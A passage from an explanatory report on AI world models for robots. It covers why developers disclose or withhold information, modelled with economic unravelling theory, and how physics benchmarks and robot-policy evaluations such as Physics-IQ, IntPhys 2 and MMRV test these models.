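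LeCun has openly stated another motive. According to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*, he regards open source as essential to innovation in business and academic research, and for countries that want to depend less on foreign technology. Outside users of AMI's code may also find its faults and improve it at no cost to the company. Built In reports that AMI is also developing products it can license, so it will have to decide whether to publish each discovery.

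Chipmakers can share models more freely because they make their money from chips. A robotics company that adopts an open model needs chips to run it, and Nvidia sells them. AMD is in the same position, which is one reason to take its promises about open models seriously. Both companies had invested in World Labs by February 2026. The commercial incentive is clear, although no chipmaker in these sources gives chip sales as its reason for openness.

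Free release can also help a product become the standard. Zhang and colleagues expect companies that deploy early to collect data that others lack and to influence technical standards, which would make their systems harder to replace. If a hundred laboratories build their tests around one company's simulator, a competitor has to persuade all of them to switch.

These motives apply to different items. Releasing weights and code attracts users, and explaining the architecture impresses potential recruits. Publishing a list of video sources does neither and may lead to lawsuits. Huxiu describes a cycle in which a company raises money, buys chips and hires people, climbs the benchmark rankings and then raises more money. A company in that cycle has a strong incentive to publish high test scores and leave out low ones.

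### The unravelling argument

Economists have studied this last problem since the early 1980s. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that if sellers know the quality of their products and can prove it at no cost, nearly all of them will disclose it, including most sellers of bad products.

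Suppose that the quality of world models, meaning how well they predict what happens to the cup, is spread evenly from 0 to 100. (The scale and the costs below are invented.) Each developer knows the quality of its own model. Buyers pay according to the quality they expect, and they know that developers who stay silent have chosen to.

If developers' quality were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and nobody disclosed anything, buyers would expect the average, 50. A developer at 80 could then raise buyers' estimate of it by 30 points by proving its quality, and every other developer above 50 would gain too. Once they have all disclosed, the silent developers range from 0 to 50 and average 25, so a developer at 40 is now better off disclosing. When everyone above 25 has done so, the remaining average falls to 12.5, and the process continues until only a developer at 0 has no reason to disclose. Economists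 call this unravelling, and at the end of it buyers can treat any silent developer as the worst.

Businesses don't act as if they expect unravelling, in which every seller except the worst discloses its quality voluntarily. In 1998 the National Restaurant Association strongly opposed a rule that made restaurants in Los Angeles County display their hygiene grades. If every restaurant except the dirtiest had wanted to reveal its grade, the association would have had little reason to fight the rule. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of the research, Dranove and Jin (2010) treat the question of why unravelling doesn't happen as a central theoretical problem.

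The argument relies on several conditions that world-model developers often don't meet. One is that buyers can check what a developer claims. World Labs can report that Atlas follows a camera path better than its rivals, but an outsider can't repeat the comparison without knowing which pictures World Labs used. If buyers can't check a claim, a weak developer can make the same claim as a strong one, and buyers can't use it to tell them apart.

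Silence is a reliable sign of bad news only if everyone also agrees on what counts as good news. Any buyer would prefer a higher success rate at pushing cups. But if a developer trained its model on ten million hours of internet video, an engineer might be impressed while a film studio might consider legal action. A developer that withholds that number could be hiding a strength from one audience or a weakness from another.

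The public also can't infer much from a company's silence if the company has privately told its investors the facts. Jang's start-up, for example, told investors things that it didn't tell the public. If investors are already informed, public silence does the company very little harm.

### When disclosure is costly

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) examines cases where disclosure itself does harm, for example by helping competitors. In such cases, some developers with decent models stay silent because the harm would outweigh the gain in reputation.

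Let the cost be 20, in the same points as quality. A developer at quality *q* ends up with *q* − 20 if it discloses. If it stays silent, it gets the average quality of all silent developers. There is a threshold *t* at which the two are equal, and since everyone from 0 to *t* is silent, their average is *t*/2. So

*t* − 20 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 40.

Developers below 40 stay silent, and their average is 20. A developer at 35 would get only 15 by disclosing, so it prefers to be taken for a 20. Silence is still bad news, but much milder than before. Buyers who assumed every silent developer was at 0 would reject some models that are nearly as good as the average one.

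The threshold is twice the cost until it reaches the top of the scale, at a cost of 50. At that cost, even a developer with a perfect model would have only 50 points left after disclosing, which is what buyers give a silent developer when everyone is silent. So nobody discloses, and buyers learn nothing from silence.

Real developers don't all lose the same amount by disclosing. Suppose half would lose nothing and the other half would lose 50 points, and buyers can't tell which are which. The average quality of the silent developers is then about 35. Developers who lose nothing by disclosing stay silent only if their quality is below 35, but the others stay silent up to 85. Buyers would then treat an excellent model and a poor one the same way if both developers were silent. If buyers could find out which developers had something valuable to protect, they could judge the two groups separately.

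A top developer may also stay silent for the opposite reason, because it feels no need to prove itself. Economists call this countersignalling, and *Incomplete Disclosure* examines evidence for it. Li and LeCun were famous before they founded their companies, so they might gain little credibility from another published test. But nobody has shown that this is why their companies publish so little.

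### When the developer has no evidence

A developer may also be silent because it doesn't know how good its model is. Ronald Dye analysed this case in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Buyers can't tell whether a silent developer has no measurement or a bad one, so a developer with a bad measurement can stay silent without revealing that it has one.

Suppose that disclosure is free but only half of the developers have a reliable measurement. Those without one are a random mixture, so their average quality is 50. Those with one stay silent if it is below some threshold *t*, and their average is *t*/2. A developer exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way, so *t* has to equal the average quality of the whole silent group:

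*t* = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × *t*/100 × *t*/2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × *t*/100).

The numerator adds up the quality of the two silent groups, and the denominator is the share of all developers that are silent. The equation simplifies to *t*² + 200*t* − 10,000 = 0, so *t* is about 41. About seven in ten of the silent developers have no measurement. The rest have a measurement below 41 and are better off withholding it.

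The two problems can also occur together. With a cost of 20 and only half of the developers having measurements, the threshold for disclosure rises to 63.

| Cost of disclosure | Developers with a reliable measurement | Who stays silent | Average quality of the silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | Only a developer at 0 | 0 |
| 20 | All | Developers below 40 | 20 |
| 50 | All | Everyone | 50 |
| 0 | 90% | Those without a measurement, and those with one below 24 | 24 |
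| 0 | 50% | Those without a measurement, and those with one below 41 | 41 |
| 20 | 50% | Those without a measurement, and those with one below 63 | 43 |

World models are probably closer to the lower rows of the table than to the first. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to judge a world model in safety-critical use. A developer could therefore have run every available test and still not know how often its model would misjudge a push in a real factory.

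In Dye's model, chance determines whether a developer has evidence, but a real developer can choose not to look for it. If it suspects that its robot drops hot drinks, it can skip the test and later say truthfully that it has no results. As long as many honest developers also lack results, buyers won't think much less of it. Buyers can weaken this excuse by asking each developer whether it ran a particular test, as well as what the result was.

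### Whether people are sceptical enough

In all these models, buyers correctly work out what silence implies. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in the laboratory with a simple game. One player had private information and decided whether to reveal it to another, who then had to act. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld was closely related to what they expected the other players to do, and those expectations were accurate on average.

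The uninformed players did worse. Without repeated feedback, many were not sceptical enough about what the others had withheld. So the informed players were right to think that they could withhold some information without being penalised.

The invented scale shows how far such trust could mislead a buyer. In the simplest case, every developer knows its quality and can prove it for free. If buyers trust a silent developer enough to assume it is at 30, every developer below 30 will stay silent. The average quality of these developers is 15, so buyers overrate them by 15 points on average. If disclosure costs 20 and buyers assume 50, every developer below 70 stays silent, and their average quality is 35. In both cases, more developers stay silent than would have done without the buyers' trust.

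Few buyers of world models get the repeated feedback that might make them warier. A hospital may buy a lifting robot once in ten years, and it never finds out how well the robots it rejected would have worked. A regulator that reviews dozens of systems has a better chance to learn. Jin and colleagues' experiment used a simple game, and a hospital can hire an engineer to advise it, so the result doesn't tell us how large the mistake would be in a real purchase. The investors Huxiu describes have experience, yet many still fund founders without looking closely at their technology.

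### Reading a particular gap

Based on the models, a reader might ask whether the developer has a missing fact and what the developer would lose by publishing it. The answers vary widely from one fact to another.

World Labs has not said how many raters and trials there were in the test in which people compared Atlas with other video generators, though it must know. The numbers would be of almost no use to a competitor, and publishing them would not affect anyone's privacy or copyright. These are close to the conditions under which unravelling should work, so a buyer has some reason to suspect that the numbers are small. But people who write launch posts often leave out details, which could also explain the omission. A buyer can ask for the numbers, and a refusal would be a much worse sign than the original omission.

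Silence about compute is harder to interpret. A developer knows roughly how much compute it used, but publishing the figure would let rivals estimate its budget and perhaps the efficiency of its methods. Even with the figure, a buyer would not know whether the robot could handle a cup, because using a lot of compute does not guarantee a good result.

Withheld weights reveal the least about a model's quality. A company that sells access to its model could give away its product by publishing them, whether the model is excellent or poor. Developers also have legal or commercial reasons to hide the sources of their training data, so their silence about those sources is not evidence that the model predicts badly. A buyer may still want a written promise that the developer will pay if a film studio sues.

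A developer would lose very little by saying whether it had run safety tests. If it won't say, it may have run tests and found a problem, or it may not have run any. The difference hardly matters to a hospital that wants a machine to lift patients, because either way the hospital has no evidence that the machine won't drop someone.

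## Tests on generated video

Outsiders can test the videos a model generates even if its developer shares no test results. Anyone with access to the model can give it a picture of a cup and a gripper, ask for a video of the gripper pushing the cup, and examine the result. Researchers have built more than a dozen benchmarks, which are standard sets of such tests. Many mainly measure how good a clip looks, but a clip can look excellent even when the cup moves in a physically impossible way.

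### What the visual scores measure

VBench, published in 2024, is one of the most widely used benchmarks for video generators. It splits quality into separate measures, and a program computes each one. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena*, borrow several of these for a benchmark of robot videos and add others. The main ones work like this:

- For image quality, a program trained to spot blur, noise and overexposure rates each frame.
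- For consistency, a vision model turns each frame into a list of numbers that describes its content, and the benchmark compares that list with those of the first frame and the one before. If the cup turned into a bowl, the numbers would change.
- For smoothness, a program guesses a frame from its neighbours and compares the guess with the frame in the clip. Jerky movement makes the guess worse.
- For the match to the prompt, an AI model that can watch video judges whether the clip follows the instruction.

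Suppose a generated clip shows the gripper pushing the cup 5 cm and stopping, after which the cup glides on across the table at a constant speed. Friction would have stopped a real cup almost at once, but the clip still scores well on measures that don't include friction. Image quality is high because every frame is sharp, and consistency is high because the cup keeps its shape and colour. Smoothness is high because the cup moves the same distance between each frame and the next, which makes the frames easy to guess. The clip also matches its prompt, which asked for a gripper pushing a cup across a table.

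WorldScore, a 2025 benchmark that Fei-Fei Li co-wrote, also covers control and 3D accuracy but does not test physics, according to Shang and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks.

### Two blocks on a ramp

Measuring the physics in a generated clip is difficult because the clip has no scale. A viewer can't tell whether a block is sliding too slowly or is larger and further away than it looks. *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by putting two objects in the same scene and comparing them.

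In one of their tests, two blocks of different mass slide down identical ramps. The acceleration of a sliding block is

*a* = *g*(sin θ − μ cos θ),

where *g* is gravity, θ the angle of the ramp and μ the friction coefficient. Mass does not appear in the formula, so both blocks must arrive at the same time, whatever the scale or frame rate. If they arrive at times *t*₁ and *t*₂, the score is

*S* = 1 − |*t*₁ − *t*₂| ÷ (*t*₁ + *t*₂).

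Blocks that arrive together score 1. If, for example, one takes 1 second and the other 1.5 seconds, the score is 0.8. A viewer who saw either block alone would probably notice nothing wrong.

The Principia benchmark has 529 scenes covering eight kinds of motion, including pendulums, bouncing balls and collisions. Thozhiyoor and colleagues gave six generators the first frame of each scene and a written prompt. All six scored around 0.8 on VBench, but their averages on Principia ranged from 0.15 to 0.42. Wan2.2-14B, an open model from Alibaba, scored highest, at 0.419, ahead of two closed Google models, Omni (0.409) and Veo 3.1 (0.379).

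These averages may exaggerate the problem. In the momentum tests, a clip earns credit if the correct block travels further, so random guessing should succeed about half the time, yet every model scored below 0.08. Something besides wrong physics, such as blocks that never moved, may have lowered these scores. Even without the momentum tests and the projectile tests, which use the same kind of scoring, the best average is only about 0.52.

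### Comparison with filmed experiments

Another method is to film a real event and check whether the model can predict it. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (Motamed, 2026) presents Physics-IQ, a benchmark of 66 experiments with solids, liquids, heat, light and magnets. In one, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of falling dominoes. The researchers filmed each experiment twice from three angles, which gave 396 eight-second videos. The model receives a description and either the first three seconds of the video or only the frame at the three-second mark, and must generate the remaining five seconds.

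A program then marks where things move in the real and generated videos and measures how much the marked areas overlap. One measure covers only where movement happens, a second covers where and when, and a third covers where and how strongly. A fourth compares the pixels directly. Two takes of the same real experiment never match exactly, so the match between real takes sets the maximum score. For the location of movement, the real takes overlap by 66.4% on average.

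The best score on the original *Physics IQ Benchmark* leaderboard was 29.5 out of 100. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) reports that the record had reached 62.6 by June 2026. Movement in the record-holder's clips overlapped with the real movement by 43.9%, about two-thirds of the ceiling. This is real progress on the benchmark, but some teams now develop methods specifically to raise their Physics-IQ scores, so part of the gain may not carry over to other scenes.

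Rädsch and colleagues also found faults in the benchmark itself. Of the 198 videos used for scoring, 69 had unclear prompts and 59 contained stray movement that had nothing to do with the experiment. One prompt described a stationary rubber duck without ruling out other events, and Wan 2.2 generated a hand that reached in and touched it. The researchers rewrote the prompts, removed the stray movement and gave every video equal weight. They then tested six models under the old and new rules:

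| Model | Developer | Access | Original score | Verified score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | xAI | Closed | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | Tencent | Open | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | Alibaba | Open | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | Nvidia | Open | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | OpenAI | Closed | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | Pruna AI | Closed | 22.5 | 25.3 |

Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third although the model had not changed, so gaps of two or three points are a weak basis for a buyer's choice. All six models are also far below 100, the score a second real take of the same scene would get.

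### Access to closed models

Sora 2 scored much higher shortly after its release than it does in the table. Rädsch and colleagues measured a score of 42.8 in October 2025, 13.5 in December with the same prompts, and an average of 12.7 in April 2026. Unwanted camera movement accounted for part of the low score, and better prompts roughly doubled the score. The cause of the drop is unclear, and nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the October version to find out what changed.

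Outsiders usually test closed models through a programming interface, sometimes at the developer's expense. Pruna AI gave Rädsch and colleagues credits for its model, and *PISA Experiments* (2025), a study of falling objects, received credits from Runway and Kling AI. A company that dislikes its score can decline to help next time, though accepting credits doesn't make the results wrong. Tests can also need a lot of video. *PhyWorldBench* (2025) used 12,600 clips to compare five closed and seven open models.

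None of the three closed models in the table has a published size. Grok and Sora 2 also don't let users set the seed, the number that fixes the random starting noise, so a tester can't reproduce a particular clip.

World Labs' Atlas and AMI Labs' models are not among those tested in *Principia*, *Physics-IQ Verified* or *WorldArena*.

### Judgement by people and by AI models

People can assess events that a program can't easily track, such as a splash. In a study of Physics-IQ, Motamed showed participants pairs of clips side by side, all blurred equally so that sharpness would not influence the choice. Their preferences broadly agreed with the benchmark's rankings, especially where the models differed a lot in quality.

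Many benchmarks give judges a checklist. *WorldModelBench* (2025) scores each clip 0 or 1 on five rules: objects must not move without a force, deform strangely, pass through each other or float, and liquids must flow naturally. A clip of a cup sliding 20% too far would probably pass all five. *PhyGround* (2026) distinguishes 13 physical laws and gives judges an expected outcome to compare with the clip for each of its 250 prompts. *VideoPhy-2*, a benchmark of everyday actions, counts a clip as a success only if it scores at least 4 for matching the prompt and at least 4 for physics, so a close match to the prompt can't make up for impossible motion.

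Human judges are expensive, and *PhyGround* notes that they get tired and develop habits. AI judges are cheaper but less reliable. Thozhiyoor and colleagues showed four of them videos that either obeyed or broke a physical rule. The best was right about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing. If every correct clip in a test is real and every faulty one is generated, an AI judge can score well by recognising generated video rather than physical faults. Reka's *PhysicalRealismBench* therefore pairs each faulty clip with an otherwise identical clip without the fault.

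*WorldArena* shows how much an AI judge's ratings can differ from a program's measurements. Shang and colleagues tested 14 models on videos of two-armed robots handling objects. The AI judge rated how plausible the contact between robot and object looked, and the program compared the path of the robot's arm with its path in the reference recording. All scores for the models below run from 0 to 1.

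| Model | Image quality | Plausible contact (AI judge) | Accuracy of the arm's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.6 (closed) | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Veo 3.1 (closed) | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| IRASim (robot model) | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| CtrlWorld (robot model) | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.48 |

Human raters also gave Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 the highest marks for physics, although the robot arms in their videos followed the reference path much less closely. The path comparison is somewhat unfair to these two models, because the researchers could train the robot models further on similar recordings and because a robot can pick up a bottle correctly by more than one path. But a video of a different path, however plausible, doesn't help an engineer who wants to know what a particular command will do.

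*WorldArena* averages its 16 video measures into a single score. This score correlated at 0.825 with human ratings but only 0.360 with the models' success at planning robot actions. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) adds touch and real robots to the tests.

### Training on simple motion

All these benchmarks test finished models whose training data is usually unknown. If a model correctly predicts how a cup falls, it may have learned how things fall, or its training data may have included a very similar example. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) distinguished between these possibilities by training their own models on videos they had made.

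"How Far Is Video Generation from World Model: A Physical Law Perspective" tested video models on three kinds of video made with a simple two-dimensional simulator: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball thrown sideways and falling. The training sets contained 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos, and the models ranged from 22.5 million to 310 million parameters. In each test, the model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out each ball's speed, and generated the rest. A program then located each ball in every frame and compared its speed with the correct speed.

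Some test videos had speeds and ball sizes within the training range, but none was an exact copy of a training video. On those showing a ball at constant speed, the largest model trained on the most data had an average error of 0.012. This is almost perfect, since the measuring program had an error of 0.010 even on correct videos. When the speeds or sizes were outside the training range, the error rose to 0.427, about 36 times as high.

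More data did not solve this. A mid-sized model's errors outside the range were 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its training set grew from 30,000 to 3 million videos. A larger model, with 456 million parameters, did no better.

Further experiments suggested why. Kang and colleagues trained a model only on fast balls, with speeds from 2.5 to 4, and then showed it the start of a video with a slower ball. In the model's continuation, the ball tended to speed up towards the speeds in the training videos. When the training set also included mirrored videos, in which fast balls moved left, a slow ball moving right would sometimes turn round, although no force acted on it. The model had apparently matched the slow ball to a training video of a ball going the other way.

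Leaving out the middle of the range had a similar effect. A model trained on speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4 shifted intermediate speeds towards one group or the other. When the researchers narrowed the gap, the model reproduced most of the missing speeds correctly.

The researchers also tested which features the model used to match a new video to its training examples. After training on red balls and blue squares, the model was given the start of a video with a blue ball, and it turned the ball into a square. In all 1,400 tests of this kind, it kept the colour and changed the shape. Tests with other pairs of features showed that colour took priority, followed by size, speed and then shape. A model with these priorities could turn a red cup into a red bowl.

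The models did much better with new combinations of familiar objects. In a more complicated simulator, the researchers chose four objects at a time from eight types and let them fall and collide. This allows 70 combinations, of which they kept 10 for testing. Human raters judged 67% of the clips of new combinations physically abnormal when the training set had 6 combinations, and 10% when it had 60. The training set also grew from 600,000 videos to 6 million, so the added variety may not explain all of the improvement.

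These findings make undisclosed training data a serious problem for anyone testing a commercial model. Suppose a model handles twenty different pushes of a cup correctly. If its training set included pushes at those speeds, a factory can learn little from the results about how the model would handle a faster push. An outsider who doesn't know the range of speeds in the training set can't deliberately test beyond it.

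Kang and colleagues' models were small, however, and were trained only on simple shapes. A commercial generator's training data includes huge amounts of internet video and covers a much wider range, so a real task is less likely to fall outside it.

### Later evidence on learning physics

Tests of larger models partly support Kang and colleagues' conclusion that scale alone is not enough. *Towards World Simulator* (Meng, 2025) reports that neither larger models nor better prompts fully solve the physical problems in a benchmark of everyday scenes. Thozhiyoor and colleagues found that Nvidia's Cosmos 2.5 improved only from 0.15 to 0.20 when its size rose from 2 billion to 14 billion parameters, while Wan2.2's score doubled, from 0.21 to 0.42, between its 5-billion and 14-billion versions. In both families, the larger version did worse than the smaller one on at least one kind of motion.

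A clip may also be correct partly because its prompt described the outcome. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple may fall because the model has captured the dynamics of the scene or because the prompt included the fall. Rädsch and colleagues' rewritten prompts describe the set-up and what starts the motion but leave out the result.

The main revision to Kang and colleagues' account comes from examining the models' internal activity. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran three open video generators backwards, from finished video to noise, on videos of possible and impossible events. They recorded the models' internal activity during this process, then trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of video apart using only that activity.

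With the best of the three models, a small version of Wan, the classifier was right 81% of the time on videos it had not seen. It did no better than chance when it used only the compressed video that goes into the model, so the information must arise inside the generator. The researchers could also recover the starting position and speed of Kang and colleagues' thrown balls quite accurately from the internal activity.

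So a generator can contain information about physics and still produce a physically implausible clip. Kang and colleagues' results about the output still stand, but bad output doesn't show that the model has learned nothing about physics. Esmati and colleagues caution that their method shows only that the information can be read out, not that the model represents physical laws. Outsiders can repeat this kind of study only on models whose weights they have.

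### Leaving the room and coming back

A world model for a robot also has to keep track of things the camera can't see, an ability psychologists call object permanence. If the robot leaves the kitchen and returns a minute later, the generated video should still show the cup where it was. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) explains that a short clip of the cup in full view can't test this.

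*MemoBench* (2026) uses 360 clips to test whether models make an object reappear after it disappears from view. No model scored above 0.6 out of 1 for reappearance. Some models scored high on consistency because they barely moved the camera, so the object never left the picture. Models that followed camera instructions did move the camera, but they still did not reliably make the object reappear.

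Other benchmarks let a user or program explore a generated world. *WorldRoamBench* (2026) includes routes that go out and come back the same way, and finds that models generate a different scene on the way back. In *WorldProbe* (2026), most models scored around or below the middle of a ten-point scale for long-range consistency. Even in a good example, the general layout stayed the same but the details changed.

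*LongWM-Bench* (November 2026) has 300 tasks, each lasting 60 to 180 seconds, with delayed and repeated returns to the same place. Models whose worlds looked equally consistent could differ greatly in what they preserved between visits. Some models also followed camera commands accurately but simulated physics poorly.

These results don't give a fixed time for which current models stay consistent, because a model may keep a scene stable for minutes if the camera stays put but lose it much sooner if the user walks away. *WorldProbe* reports that models can't reliably preserve places once the user has moved beyond the immediate surroundings. A buyer can conclude only that one to three minutes of exploration is enough to expose serious failures.

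A longer video is therefore not evidence of a better memory. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* suggests checking whether an object that comes back into view is the same one in the same place, or only a new image that resembles it. Some developers add a separate memory that stores what the model has already generated. But a stored image can mislead the model if the scene has changed. If the robot pushes the cup 5 cm just as it turns away, the model should show the cup in its new position when the robot looks back.

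### Surprise in latent models

None of these tests works directly on a latent-prediction model of the kind AMI Labs is developing, because it generates no video. Researchers instead borrow a method from studies of infants, who tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. The model receives part of a video and predicts the latent state of the next part. Researchers then compute the actual latent state of that part and measure how far the prediction was from it. This prediction error, treated as the model's "surprise", should be larger for an impossible event than for a possible one.

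A busy scene is harder to predict than a plain one, so the size of a model's prediction error means little on its own. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses four versions of each scene. In one example, a ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by bricks, and it either keeps going or changes course. Keeping going is possible only on the clear path, and changing course only on the blocked one. A model can't do well just by having a higher error for one kind of movement. Nor can it do well by compressing every scene to the same numbers, because its error would then be zero for possible and impossible videos alike.

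The older IntPhys benchmark used simple scenes, and Meta's latent model V-JEPA scored 98% on it. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) cited results like this as evidence that latent prediction is enough to develop an understanding of basic physics. *IntPhys 2* uses realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that pass out of sight. On its hardest set of 344 videos, V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%. People scored 92.4%. These results date from August 2025, and newer models may do better.

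Esmati and colleagues' work also complicates the case for latent prediction. On the older, simpler tests, their classifier got better results from the internal activity of video generators than from V-JEPA 2, with 81% against 71% for the best model of each type. A trained classifier and a raw prediction error measure different things, so results from the two methods can't establish which type of model is better.

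Meta's research laboratory, FAIR, keeps the answers to the hardest set private and scores submissions through its *Leaderboard*, which makes it difficult to train on the answers. But a tester still needs access to the model's predictions. If a company sold a robot but kept its latent states secret, outsiders could not run the surprise test.

### Films and games

Most of these failures arguably don't matter in film-making, because a director can watch a clip and reject it, and cartoons break physical laws on purpose. Human ratings of how a clip looks measure nearly what film-makers want, so a comparison such as World Labs' rater study of Atlas is a sensible test for this use.

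Games need somewhat more. A player who leaves a sword in a room expects to find it there later, so the tests that return to a place apply directly. A billiards game also needs believable collisions, although the designer can choose different rules as long as they stay consistent throughout.

The objection does not apply to robots, even when filmmakers and robot developers use the same model. A film audience won't notice if a cup slides 2 cm too far, but on a real table that can be enough to make it fall off.

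## Tests of whether a world model predicts what robots do

A developer wants to know which of two robot policies drops fewer cups. Finding out on a real robot is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a robotics project that needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials. If a world model could predict the results, the developer could run thousands of trials on a computer and use the real robot only for the best policies. Researchers check whether a model can do this by running the same policies inside it and on real robots, then comparing the success rates.

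### From a camera image to a success rate

The test that Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Ctrl-World*, ran on their video model for robot arms follows the usual procedure:

1. The researchers set up a real scene, such as a cup on a table, and record what the robot's cameras see.
2. The policy receives the images and a written instruction, and chooses the next second of movement, which consists of 15 commands.
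3. The world model receives the images and the commands, and generates what the cameras would show during that second.
4. The last generated images go back to the policy, which chooses the next second of movement. This loop repeats about 20 times.
5. A person watches the finished video and decides whether the robot completed the task.
6. The researchers run the same policy on the real robot from the same starting scene, and compare the two success rates.

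After the first image, the policy sees only what the model generates. If the model generates a cup in the wrong place, the policy reaches for the wrong place. *OSCAR* (2026) uses a simpler test that replays the commands a real robot has already carried out. This tests the video prediction, but the policy can't react to the generated images. It also saves no robot time when evaluating a new policy, because the robot has to perform the task first to supply the commands.

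Some researchers replace the human viewer with an AI model. In the WorldGym test environment, an AI model judges each video five times, and the majority verdict is used, according to *World-Gymnast* (2026). Repeated judging reduces the effect of random errors but doesn't correct consistent ones, such as mistaking a cup balanced on the rim of a box for a cup inside it.

### Correlation and rank violation

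Most studies summarise the comparison with one or both of two numbers. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the predicted and real success rates follow a straight line. With *x* for the real rate of each policy, *y* for the predicted rate, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages,

*r* = Σ(*xᵢ* − x̄)(*yᵢ* − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(*xᵢ* − x̄)² × Σ(*yᵢ* − ȳ)²].

It runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means that all the points lie on a rising line.

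The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how badly the model misorders the policies. For each policy *i*, researchers look at every other policy *j* that the model puts on the wrong side of it, and take the largest real difference among those pairs. They then average over all *n* policies:

MMRV = (1/*n*) Σ*ᵢ* max*ⱼ* |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| × *wᵢⱼ*,

where *wᵢⱼ* is 1 if the model puts the pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. A perfect ranking scores 0.

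Suppose a developer tests three policies and gets these results (the numbers are invented):

| Policy | Real success | Predicted success | Real minus average | Predicted minus average | Largest real gap in a misordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.233 | 0.083 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.033 | 0.133 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.267 | −0.217 | 0 |

The products of each policy's two differences from the average add up to 0.0817. The denominator is √(0.1267 × 0.0717) = 0.0953, so the correlation is about 0.86. Despite this high correlation, a developer who relied on the model would choose B, which succeeds 20 percentage points less often than A. The MMRV is (0.20 + 0.20 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.13.

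Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculated how much a developer could lose by choosing the policy with the highest prediction. If *K* policies are compared and none tie for the highest prediction, the loss is at most *K* × MMRV ÷ 2. In the example, this limit is 3 × 0.133 ÷ 2 = 0.20, which is exactly what the developer loses. For a correlation of *r*, the limit is √(*K*(1 − *r*²) ÷ 2), which in the example allows a loss of more than 60 points. With fifteen or more policies, a correlation of 0.9 gives no guarantee about the loss.

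Viola collected 51 correlations from eleven papers on robot evaluation. None is high enough to guarantee a choice within five points of the best. Even with the highest correlation, 0.995, the choice could be 14.4 points worse than the best. These are worst cases, and the actual losses are often much smaller.

The MMRV can also miss errors that matter when a developer wants one policy for several tasks. Suppose policy A succeeds at 90% of cup tasks and 40% of drawer tasks, and policy B at 30% and 50%. A is better overall, averaging 65% to B's 40%. A world model predicts 50% and 10% for A, and 45% and 60% for B. It ranks the policies correctly on each task, so the MMRV within each task is 0. But its predicted averages are 30% for A and 52.5% for B, so a developer who relies on them picks the worse policy. Viola therefore recommends publishing the real and predicted results for every policy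 and task. A paper that can't include all of these should at least report each policy's real and predicted averages alongside the MMRV.

Neither number measures how accurate the predicted rates are. If a model predicted exactly half the real rate for every policy, the correlation would be 1 and the MMRV 0. Such a model would be good enough for choosing between policies, but not for a factory that needs to know whether a robot drops one cup in ten or one in a hundred.

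### Results on real robots

Guo and colleagues' results show how large this difference can be. They tested three openly released policies from Physical Intelligence on seven tasks. The averages in this table come from their task-by-task results:

| Policy | Seven tasks, real | Seven tasks, predicted | Drawer, real | Drawer, predicted | Laptop, real | Laptop, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
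| π0 | 34% | 19% | 5% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 48% | 29% | 15% | 5% | 50% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 76% | 49% | 80% | 30% | 70% | 5% |

The model ranked the three averages correctly, but all 21 of its predictions for individual tasks were too low. A developer relying on it would have chosen the best of the three but got the wrong answer about whether π0.5 could close a laptop.

Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues tested more tasks in *WorldGym*, running three older policies (OpenVLA, Octo and RT-1-X) in their video model. According to *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), they used 17 tasks with 10 starting images each, for a total of 510 rollouts across the three policies. The real success rates came from another team's published trials. Across the 51 combinations of policy and task, the correlation between success rates in the model and in the real trials was 0.785. Viola calculated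 that an engineer who used WorldGym to choose a policy for each task would lose 1.2 points on average compared with perfect choices. Using the best overall policy for every task would lose 2.4 points, so the model offered little gain on these tasks.

Google DeepMind's study used more policies and many more real trials, with more than 1,600 trials in total. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), the company adapted its Veo 2 video generator to predict the views from four cameras on a two-armed robot. It compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typing errors or were in Spanish. Each generated episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. On familiar kinds of scene, the model ranked the policies accurately,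 but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

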